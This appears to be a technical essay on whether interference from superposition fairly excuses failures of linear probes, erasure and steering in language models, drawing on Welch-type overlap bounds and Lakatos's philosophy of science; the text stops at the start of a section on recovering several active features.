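# Superposition Interference as a Defence of Linear Representation Claims

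## Linear representation, superposition and interference

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a neural network stores each concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its internal activity. If it holds, simple linear algebra is enough to detect a concept inside a language model, delete it, or strengthen it. Researchers routinely do all three, but the results are often imperfect. Detectors make errors, deleted concepts remain recoverable by other means, and an edit aimed at one behaviour changes others. Defenders of the hypothesis commonly attribute these failures to interference. They argue that the network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the concepts disturb one another. Judging this defence requires careful definitions, because "linear" covers several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

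*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that in word vectors "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". It attributes the spread of the current name to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks. By the survey's count, two new papers used the term in 2022 and 447 did in 2025, and a substantial share of the literature uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify a method.

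### Basic terms

An activation vector is the list of d numbers that one layer of a network produces for an input, where d is the layer's width. For example, a layer of width 4,096 produces 4,096 numbers at the last word of "Il fait froid".

A feature is a property that has a value on every input. "The text is in French" has the value 1 on "Il fait froid" and 0 on "It is cold". Features in this sense exist whether or not any network represents them. The definition doesn't specify which properties count as features, and Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on that choice.

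A linear probe is a classifier or regressor that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one that detects French, a researcher records the activations for many French and English sentences and fits the weights that best separate the two languages.

Linear erasure edits activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this while changing the activations as little as possible. In one test, it removes gender information from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model.

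Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. The edit is x′ = x + αv, where x is the activation vector, v the direction and α the strength. Adding an English-to-French vector, for instance, should switch the output from English to French.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people use "linear representation" to mean three different things: that a concept corresponds to a one-dimensional subspace, that a linear probe can measure it, and that a steering vector can change it without changing other concepts. They proved that the three meanings correspond to one another under a suitable choice of geometry. Their model covers only a network's final representation, just before it predicts the next word, but most probing and steering happens in earlier layers.

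### Writing a feature and reading it back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the hypothesis along a different line. Linear representation concerns how a layer writes its features. The activation vector is a sum of fixed feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

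Here m is the number of features, zᵢ is the value of feature i on the input, and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility concerns reading. For each feature there must be one fixed probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activations, bᵢ · x, comes out close to zᵢ on all the inputs of interest. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.)

Steering relies on linear representation, since adding αaᵢ to x is equivalent to raising zᵢ by α. Probing relies on linear accessibility. The literature has often treated the two as one claim. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* states, "Linear representations make features 'linearly accessible'".

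A feature can be linearly represented even when no linear probe reads it exactly, as three features in a plane show. Let their directions be a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and suppose that each input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. Linear representation holds by construction. A perfect probe b for feature 1 would need b · a₁ = 1, b · a₂ = 0 and b · a₃ = 0, so its readings would add up to 1. But the three directions add up to the zero vector, so the readings of any probe add up to 0. The errors therefore total at least 1, and at least one of them is a third or more. The probe with the smallest worst error, b = (0.67, 0), reads 0.67 when feature 1 is present and −0.33 when it is absent. Adding a constant to the probe helps, but if inputs with no active features are also included, the worst error is still at least a sixth.

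When only one feature is active, however, a small nonlinearity can remove the interference, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows with the same arrangement. If feature 1 has value 1, the dot products of x with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative numbers with zero recovers the feature values exactly, and this works for any positive value of the active feature. If all three features are equally active, the activation vector is zero, the same as for a blank input, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

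Detecting whether a feature is present is easier for a probe than recovering its value. In this example, the plain score a₁ · x is at least 0.5 whenever feature 1 is active, alone or with one other feature, and at most 0 whenever it is inactive, so a cut-off of 0.25 classifies every such input correctly. Interference can therefore cause large errors in a regression without reducing a classifier's accuracy.

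### Why directions overlap

Superposition means that a layer stores m features in d dimensions, with m larger than d. Some of the feature directions must then overlap, meaning that their dot product is not zero. In a plane, for example, an arrow perpendicular to both axes has no length. More generally, suppose a weighted sum of mutually perpendicular directions equals zero. Taking the dot product with any one of them removes every other term, so its weight must be zero. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions contains at most d linearly independent vectors.

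Whether features overlap depends on the angle between their directions, so looking at single neurons can be misleading. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular feature directions that a 45-degree rotation moves off the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original code exactly.

A network can tolerate superposition because high-dimensional spaces contain a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and because features tend to be sparse, with only a small number k of the m features active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues describe the resulting interference as one feature activating and looking like other features slightly activating. A nonlinearity can filter out this interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how models learn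 negative biases that push small spurious activations below a threshold. Linear probes lack that filter, so interference affects them more. Garg and colleagues prove bounds under which the width that one linear map needs to recover every combination of k active features grows nearly as the square of k, while a nonlinear decoder needs a width roughly proportional to k.

### What a linear readout contains

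Real activations never match the sum of feature directions perfectly, so the model needs a remainder r, which holds noise and any structure that the sum misses. The reading of probe bᵢ then splits into three parts, in the form that Shi and colleagues give:

bᵢ · x = (bᵢ · aᵢ) zᵢ + Σ (bᵢ · aⱼ) zⱼ + bᵢ · r

The first term is the signal. The sum, over every feature j other than i, is the interference, or cross-talk. Each active feature in the sum adds its value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the probe. The last term is the residual.

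As an example, let two features have directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, with an overlap of 0.6, and leave out the residual for now. The table compares two probes for feature 1, one using a₁ itself and the other using b₁ = (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to a₂.

| Active features | Activation vector | Reading with a₁ | Reading with b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
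| 2 only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

The probe along a₁ gives 0.6 when the feature is absent and 1.6 when its value is 1, while the probe b₁ gives the correct value every time. Overlap between the probe and the other features' directions therefore causes the error. Overlap between two feature directions is harmless if the probe for one can avoid overlapping with the other. Garg and colleagues make the same point with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature that share a plane.

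Avoiding cross-talk in this way can make the probe pick up more of the residual. Add r = (0.1, −0.2) to the input with both features active, so that x = (1.7, 0.6). The probe along a₁ now gives 1.7, which is 1 of signal, 0.6 of cross-talk and 0.1 of residual. The probe b₁ gives 1.25, which is 1 of signal, no cross-talk and 0.25 of residual. b₁ is 1.25 times as long as a₁, and this factor, 1/√(1 − overlap²), grows quickly as the directions get closer, reaching about 7 at an overlap of 0.99. With enough features in superposition, the other features' directions span the whole space. Only the zero vector is then perpendicular to all of them, so any useful probe picks up some cross-talk.

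This matters for the interference defence because training can set a probe's b₁ freely. Interference from one neighbouring direction therefore does not explain the probe's errors, unless the neighbour is so close that avoiding it would greatly amplify the residual. Otherwise, the defence needs many interfering directions.

In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) explains that cross-talk can produce a false positive when a feature is inactive, since its signal is then zero, and can push the reading below the detection threshold when the feature is active. Rescaling the activations does not help, because signal and cross-talk grow by the same factor. When features are correlated, however, interference can carry part of the signal. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks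 to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia text. They found that words which tend to occur together get overlapping directions, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

If a network encodes a feature in a way that no sum of fixed directions captures, such as by position along a curve, the part the sum misses ends up in the equation's residual, r. When a linear method fails, researchers who defend linearity by appealing to interference attribute the failure to cross-talk, while critics of linearity attribute it to r. Researchers can measure a probe's total error, but they don't know how much comes from each source because nobody has the full list of feature directions and values in a trained network.

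### Three anomalies that interference is meant to explain

The most obvious anomaly is probe error, where a linear probe predicts a concept poorly although the network's behaviour suggests that it represents the concept. Interference can cause this. Shi and colleagues store two independent features, each present with probability p, as opposite directions in a single dimension, so that x = z₁ − z₂. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that uses the positive part of x for one feature and the negative part for the other explains 99 per cent of the variance when p is 1 per cent. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that is present and easy to read nonlinearly.

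A weak probe score can also mean that the researchers probed for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues recount a study in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Anyone who had blamed interference for the weak score would have been wrong, and would have had no reason to try the relabelling.

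A different problem is that information can survive erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) notes that after linear erasure a nonlinear probe can readily recover the attribute, such as a person's gender. The erasure guarantee doesn't rule this out. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier beats a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. Suppose French texts sit at +1 or −1 along some axis, equally often, and English texts sit at 0. Both averages are 0, so every linear regression on that axis falls back to the constant guess, but the distance from 0 separates the languages perfectly.

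A defender of linearity can answer that the concept did have a direction, and that the traces left after erasure belong to other features packed around it. This holds only if those features are statistically related to the concept. If x is a sum of feature directions and the concept varies independently of everything else, erasing its direction removes every trace of it, however many features share the space.

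Crowding does explain the reverse kind of damage, where erasing one concept harms another. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks with 16 known features in four dimensions and gave two of the features exactly opposite directions. Erasing one of these two features with the LEACE formula roughly doubled the network's error on the other.

Off-target effects are the corresponding problem for steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight language models toward about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the output for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about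 0.007 for steering in a random direction. They cite earlier work in which making a model more concise also made it seem less expert.

Interference can explain this. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that steering is never perfectly targeted, because a push along one feature's direction also pushes neighbouring features, whose directions lie close by. In the two-feature example, adding 2a₁ to the activations raises the reading along a₂ by 1.2, more than if feature 2 had gone from absent to present. But if a later layer reads feature 2 with the vector (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to a₁, its reading does not change. Whether steering one feature affects another therefore depends on how the rest of the network reads the layer, as well as on how close the features' directions are.

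## When blaming interference is a fair defence

When a linear probe fails, the researcher has to give up at least one assumption. The network may not store the concept as a direction, or something else may have disturbed the reading. Researchers who use the interference defence choose the second explanation. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of choice for more than a century, and their best-known examples come from astronomy.

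### How scientists rescue a theory

The early twentieth-century physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that scientists test hypotheses in bundles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Newton's laws of motion and gravitation don't predict what an astronomer will see in the night sky until the astronomer adds auxiliary hypotheses about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If the prediction then fails, it follows only that something in the bundle is false, which could be the laws or an auxiliary hypothesis.

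A scientist can therefore protect almost any theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must forbid some observations, condemned defending a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption". Imre Lakatos thought this too strict, because astronomers had often defended Newton's theory this way and had been right to persist. He allowed scientists to keep a theory's central claims and adjust its auxiliary hypotheses if the adjusted theory makes predictions that neither its predecessor nor its rivals make, and if some of those predictions come true. He called a research programme that meets both conditions "progressive", and one that only explains its failures afterwards "degenerating".

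Two episodes from the nineteenth century show the difference. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given.

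Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's laws predicted, with its closest point to the Sun moving round slightly too fast, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a planet cross the Sun's face, Le Verrier calculated its orbit, and astronomers named it Vulcan. The further crossings Le Verrier predicted did not happen, and searches during solar eclipses never confirmed the planet. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the whole discrepancy without extra matter.

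Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet, first Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus and then Vulcan to explain the orbit of Mercury. Neptune existed and Vulcan did not, so the form of a defence doesn't show whether it is right. Both proposals were fair when he made them, because astronomers knew where to look for each planet and what result would count against it. Vulcan would have become an unfair defence if its supporters had answered every failed search by making the planet smaller and fainter.

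### The defence as an argument

Suppose a linear probe for "the text is in French" makes more errors than its designers expected. The interference defence is that other active features caused the extra errors by pulling the probe's reading away from its expected value.

1. If the layer represents the feature linearly and nothing else disturbs the reading, a linear probe will predict the feature with an error no larger than some tolerance ε.
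2. The best linear probe has an error larger than ε.
3. So either the layer does not represent the feature linearly, or something else disturbs the reading.
4. The layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so other active features disturb the reading.
5. This interference is large enough to cause the observed error.
6. So the probe's error is not evidence against linear representation.

Statements 1 to 3 apply Duhem's point to probes, and statement 4 introduces the auxiliary hypothesis. Statement 4 is easy to satisfy because *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defines interference so that a single overlapping pair of directions in such a layer counts, even if the overlap is far too small to matter. The defence therefore depends on statement 5, the claim about size. A defender who leaves it out has said only that some interference exists,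 not that there is enough of it to matter.

An argument by Garg and colleagues gives an upper limit on how much interference can shift a probe's reading. If at most k features are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, and the probe's overlap with every other feature's direction is at most δ, then the total interference is at most k times δ. With 20 active features and overlaps of at most 0.01, interference can shift a reading by no more than 0.2. If the reading is wrong by 0.5, something else must account for at least 0.3 of the error.

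The obstacle is that nobody has a full list of the features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned set. It found 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about individual coffee shops there. Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times more features, and that researchers may never be able to find the rarest.

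Although no search could disprove a defender's claim that these rare features caused a given probe error, they are an unlikely cause because a feature interferes only on inputs where it is active. Even billions of rare features cause large interference only if many are active at once, and researchers can try to estimate how many are.

Statement 6 has its own drawback, because a result can support a hypothesis only if the opposite result would have counted against it. If a failed probe is no evidence against linear representation, then a successful probe is no evidence for it. In practice, researchers often count successful probes as evidence while explaining away failed ones.

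Apart from interference, an accurate linear probe doesn't establish that a representation is linear. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of coordinates through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. Even when the network was untrained, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 neurons wide. They then reversed the test and tried to predict the activations from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained 99 per cent of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20 per cent in the untrained one. The untrained network had bent the coordinates into a curved surface from which a linear probe could still read them accurately.

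### What the defence concedes

If the best linear probe does not meet the tolerance, the feature is not linearly accessible at that layer for those inputs. It can still be linearly represented, and people who blame interference are often defending that claim while accepting that the feature is not linearly accessible.

This is a large concession. Someone who wants to detect deception with a probe, for example, needs a readable feature, and gains little from learning that a direction exists if interference from other features makes it unreadable. The concession also weakens an argument for linear representation itself. Elhage and colleagues argued that networks have a reason to represent features linearly because a neuron in the next layer can then pick one out in a single step. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function.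 The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the output never falls as the sum rises. A cut-off on the neuron's output therefore separates French from other texts no better than a linear classifier does. If interference defeats every linear classifier, it also defeats any one neuron of this kind. The network could still recover the feature with several neurons, but not in one step.

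The claim that a network represents features linearly also rules out almost nothing unless researchers say which features they mean and what "linear" requires of them. Any activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, one for each neuron, scaled by the neurons' values. If those values count as features, every layer of every network has a linear representation.

Olah addresses the second part in the same Anthropic update. He writes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he keeps only the mathematical one. On his account, a representation is linear if the network combines features by adding their vectors and represents a stronger version of a feature by lengthening its vector. Under this definition, a feature can occupy several dimensions, so the circle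 on which some language models place the days of the week is not automatically a counterexample.

Olah's definition suggests an experiment in which interference can't excuse an inconsistent result. The experimenter changes one feature of a text from 0 to 1 and leaves all the others alone. If the representation is linear, this adds that feature's direction to the activation vector. Subtracting the old vector from the new one cancels every other feature, however much they overlap, so the difference should be the same in every text. However, it is hard to change only one feature. Translating a text into French, for example, also changes its words and spelling. A defender could blame those changes for an inconsistent result, but would have to say which ones were responsible.

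Olah also considers requiring that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function recovers a feature's strength up to some noise. He is unsure whether this criterion belongs in the definition. If it did, failed probes would again count against linearity, and the verdict would depend on how much noise the definition allows.

Changing a definition after a counterexample appears can itself be a way to rescue a claim. Olah defends the practice by citing Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*, in which a class discusses the conjecture that in every solid with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 4. The class can restrict the conjecture to "normal" solids, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if every counterexample prompts a narrower definition, the conjecture ends up covering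 only the solids for which it holds. Olah's changed definition keeps some content because it still excludes any encoding in which a longer vector means something different rather than more of the same, as when a network stores a word's position by magnitude.

### Fixing the claim in advance

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, as most papers use it, is not testable. They start from Smith's 2024 distinction between the strong version of the hypothesis, in which a network represents all the features it uses as linear directions, and the weak version, in which it represents some of them this way.

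One feature without a direction refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates. A defender can still reply that anything the directions miss behaves like noise and plays no part in the computation. If that is true, replacing the missing part with random noise of the same size should do at least as much damage as leaving it out.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, ran a test of this kind on the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Replacing the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed its predictions about three times as much as adding random errors did. Claflin notes that an earlier test by Gurnee found a factor between 2 and 4.5. The part of the activations that the autoencoder misses is therefore not random noise, although it could still consist of linear features it failed to learn. Claflin rejects the view that overlapping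 directions are just "interference or compression artifacts" and proposes that they encode how concepts combine. His results modestly support this. When he added a component that predicts the autoencoder's error from its features, 95.5 per cent of the improvement came from the component's linear part.

The weak version is much harder to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can answer any counterexample with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Evidence for it is also limited, because showing that one feature has a direction in one model establishes nothing about other features or later models.

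Lee and colleagues also describe a causal version, based on work by Park and colleagues, that concerns pairs of words differing in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". This version requires steering to leave separable concepts unchanged, so off-target effects count directly against it. However, the theory behind it covers only the last layer and doesn't extend naturally to features that have no opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

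Their remedy is to make each claim about one feature and to fix everything the claim depends on: the model, the layer, the feature, the dataset, the measure of error and the tolerance. The feature is linearly represented, in their sense, if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average error of (Wx + b) ≤ ε

over the dataset, where x is the activation vector. They treat the question of whether the network uses the feature as a separate claim, which researchers must test by changing the representation and observing the output.

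This definition concerns what a linear map can read, so in the terms used here it defines linear accessibility. Interference counts towards the error, so a claim is false once the error exceeds ε, even if interference is the cause. The dispute is then about what ε should be, and the definition gives no rule for choosing it.

If French appears in one text in a thousand, a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "not French" has an error of 0.1 per cent, so it passes if the tolerance is 1 per cent. The tolerance therefore has to be lower than the error of a constant guess.

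The timing of the tolerance also matters. Suppose a probe misclassifies 12 per cent of texts. The claim is false with a tolerance of 10 per cent but true with 15 per cent. If researchers choose 15 per cent after seeing the result, on the grounds that some interference is expected, then ε protects the claim from refutation just as the word "some" did in the weak version. Announcing 15 per cent beforehand prevents this, but the number is still not based on how much interference to expect. Superposition theory can supply a better one, because it ties the expected error to the number of active features and the overlaps between their directions.

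Another way to rescue a linear representation claim is to redefine the feature after a probe fails, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello pieces. Their redefinition met Lakatos's standard because the new probe could have failed but succeeded.

### How researchers have used the defence

Some researchers have offered interference as an explanation without testing it. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a network that compresses three-dimensional shapes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 512 features, then gradually removed single features, about 848,000 times in all, and recorded the point at which half the damage had appeared. That point usually fell near the middle of the removal for features with large effects, but clustered in two places, one early and one late, for features with small effects.

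They suggest that the network had learned to "redistribute interference from superposition" towards the less important features. They rule out imprecise measurement as an alternative because it would have widened the clusters without moving them. But they call the interference account a hypothesis and leave experiments on toy models to future work. The directions they already have allow a more direct test. For each shape, the interference on the removed feature can be calculated from the overlaps and the active features, and the sign of that interference should predict whether the halfway point comes early or late.

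*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a test of a simple overlap explanation, in a study where steering a model towards one behaviour also induced another. The obvious explanation was that the directions for the two behaviours overlapped. To check, the researchers behind *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the overlapping part of the steering vector v with the formula

ṽ = v − (v · u / u · u) u

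where u is the direction of the untargeted behaviour. The new vector ṽ is perpendicular to u. It still produced the targeted behaviour, but it also still induced the other one, at rates that peaked at between 60 and 80 per cent. Overlap between the two directions therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

A defender could reply that later layers read the second behaviour along some vector other than u. The two-feature example from the previous section shows that this is possible. Removing the overlap with a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from a₁ = (1, 0) gives (0.64, −0.48). If a later layer reads feature 2 with (0, 1.25), the original vector leaves that reading unchanged, while the vector with the overlap removed lowers it by 0.6. But unless the defender says which vector the later layers use, the reply only makes the interference claim harder to test.

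Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested a more specific account. They write that earlier work had treated off-target effects as "primarily a consequence of random superposition of features", in which case the effects should follow no meaningful pattern. In Google's Gemma 3 models, they used pairs of opposite words to build directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They then shifted individual words' vectors along one scale and asked the model to judge the words on the others. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model associate it more with "kind". The off-target effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions, which measures how closely they align.

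This result supports the interference account's claim that overlap predicts the side effects, but undermines its claim that the overlap comes from a lack of space. The embeddings have more than 1,000 dimensions, so 28 directions could easily have been perpendicular, and the overlaps matched the pattern in how people rate the same words. "Kind" and "beautiful" overlap because they are related in meaning.

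A contaminated steering direction is sometimes also called interference, but it is a different problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how a direction estimated from limited examples can absorb other concepts in those examples. If most of the French examples are recipes, for instance, the "French" direction will partly mean "food". Better examples would fix this but would not remove the overlap between the true directions. The study includes a synthetic superposition setting, which lets the researchers vary such factors deliberately. How much contamination occurs in a real language model has to be measured separately.

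### Four requirements for a testable defence

These cases and the astronomical ones suggest four requirements for an interference defence that could turn out to be wrong.

1. The defender fixes the size of the interference before seeing the probe's error. A predicted error of 0.2 can fail. "Some interference" can't.

2. The prediction rests on quantities that researchers measured independently of the failure, such as the overlaps between directions and the number of active features. Inferring from an error of 0.3 that the interference must be 0.3 explains nothing. Sparse autoencoders can supply directions, but their training already assumes that activations are sums of directions, so they can't be the only evidence for that assumption.

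3. The defender says which features interfere. If the culprits for a French probe are "Belgian news" and "wine", the probe's error should shrink on texts that contain neither. When the interfering features are too rare or too numerous to name, the defender can still predict how the error should change with the number of active features.

4. The defence rules something out, and the defender says in advance what that is. It could be an error that stays the same when the named features are absent, or a change in activations that differs from text to text when only one feature changes. Le Verrier's calculations ruled out an empty patch of sky where Neptune should have been, and they also ruled out the empty sky that astronomers found when they looked for Vulcan.

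## How much overlap capacity bounds force

To specify the size of interference in advance, a defender can start from geometry. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and a theorem Lloyd Welch published in 1974 gives the minimum overlap. More recent theorems limit how many active features linear probes can read at once.

### The smallest possible overlap

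The dot products of m feature directions a₁, …, aₘ, each of length 1 in d dimensions, form an m × m table called the Gram matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the overlap aᵢ · aⱼ, so every diagonal entry is 1. The argument uses the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors.

1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m.
2. The directions lie in d dimensions, so at most d eigenvalues differ from zero.
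3. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If d numbers have a total of m, their squares have the smallest sum when each number equals m/d, and that sum is m²/d.
4. The diagonal supplies m of this amount, so the overlaps must supply the rest:

sum of squared overlaps ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

This is the total-overlap bound. The table has m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest square is at least as big as the average one, which gives the Welch bound:

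largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the formula gives √(1/4) = 0.5, the size of the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. For 1,000,000 features at width 4,096, it gives √(995,904 / 4,095,995,904), or about 0.0156. The root-mean-square overlap, which is the square root of the average squared overlap, can't be smaller than the formula's value either.

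Once m is several times d, adding features hardly raises the minimum. At width 4,096 it is 0.011 for 8,192 features and 0.0148 for 40,960, and the formula never exceeds 1/√d, which is 0.0156. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives a family of such bounds by similar geometric arguments. The next bound in the family keeps rising with m, but at this width it reaches only 0.019 even for a billion features.

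A set of directions can't always reach these minimums. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) explains that only an equiangular tight frame meets the Welch bound exactly. In such a frame, every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount and the directions cover the space evenly. The frame has at most d² members, and for many combinations of m and d nobody knows whether one exists.

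The minimum average squared overlap is much easier to reach, and reaching it proves little. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the example of a layer that reuses d perpendicular directions for many features. The average is exactly the minimum, but features that share a direction cannot be told apart.

### Limits on probes, and exceptions for single features

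Borobia and colleagues show that the minimum total overlap also applies to trained probes, even though training can choose a probe that avoids some of the other features' directions. They scale each probe so that it responds to its own feature with strength 1, then put the products bᵢ · aⱼ in a table. The diagonal still adds up to m and the table still has rank at most d, so the same bound follows. Shrinking a probe reduces its cross-talk and its signal by the same factor.

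However, an individual feature can escape interference completely. Borobia and colleagues calculate that the smallest total squared cross-talk a probe for feature i can achieve is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the feature's leverage, between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the features add up to d, the number of dimensions. A feature with leverage 1 has a dimension to itself, and its best probe has no cross-talk. If a million features share 4,096 dimensions equally, each has a leverage of 0.0041 and a minimum total squared cross-talk of about 243. The bound therefore constrains the features as a group and can't show that a particular feature, such as "the text is in French", suffers any interference.

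Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, had earlier proposed a similar measure, the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = (aᵢ · aᵢ)² / Σⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, 2/3 for each of three features 120 degrees apart, and 1/2 for each of two features pointing in opposite directions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most d, so they describe capacity as the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives.

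If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of feature i's variance that a probe along aᵢ explains. The best linear probe explains a share equal to the feature's leverage, and the leverages also add up to at most d. At width 4,096, linear probes can therefore explain 90 per cent of the variance of each of at most 4,551 uncorrelated features. With a million features, the average share explained is at most 0.41 per cent. The same limit applies to the earlier example of two features in one dimension, where the best linear readout explained half the variance of each.

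The capacity limit helps defend a linear representation claim mainly when the feature is rare in the data. A feature that is active in one text in 100,000 has so little variance that even slight interference exceeds it. But researchers often train probes on balanced data, where, for example, half the texts are French. The variance of "French" is then 0.25, while ten other active features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions add a variance of only about 10/4,096, or 0.0024. A linear probe should therefore explain about 99 per cent of the variance, so the capacity limit doesn't account for a poor score on balanced data.

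Capacity can also indicate which features are likely to suffer interference. Scherlis and colleagues study a small network that must compute a weighted sum of squared inputs with too few neurons. The best solution gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the least important. Features in between share dimensions, but only if their values, like those of sparse features, are usually near zero and occasionally large. If language models behave similarly, interference is a less plausible explanation for a probe's failure on a feature that the model relies on heavily.

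*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) analyses the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and proves that when the features use up all the capacity, they split into groups that occupy separate subspaces. Features in different groups don't interfere. In such a network, a defender could name the features that interfere with a given feature, because they would all belong to its group.

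### Why exponentially many directions fit

Random choice shows that a million directions with small overlaps exist, which the Welch bound doesn't show because it only gives a minimum overlap. If each of a direction's d entries is set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, every direction has length 1, and the overlap between two of them is an average of d random signs. The signs mostly cancel, which leaves a typical overlap of about 1/√d, almost equal to the minimum. Using the best linear probes, Borobia and colleagues found an average squared overlap within 0.05 per cent of the minimum in seven sets of random directions. A network can therefore come close to the minimum without having learned an efficient arrangement.

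Large overlaps are rare. Garg and colleagues' proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far sums of independent terms fall from their expected value, to show that a given pair overlaps by more than μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair does so is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this is below 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. The number of directions m can therefore be almost as large as e^(dμ²/4), which grows exponentially with the width d.

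At width 4,096 and a largest overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees room for about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width raises this to about 780 million. Allowing overlaps of 0.2 at the original width raises it to about 6 × 10¹⁷. A random draw of a million directions at width 4,096 keeps every overlap below 0.12 at least 84 per cent of the time.

### Recovering several active features

Interference from each active feature adds up, so a decoder may fail to recover several features at once even when each pair of features overlaps only slightly. The width needed to recover them depends on the kind of decoder.

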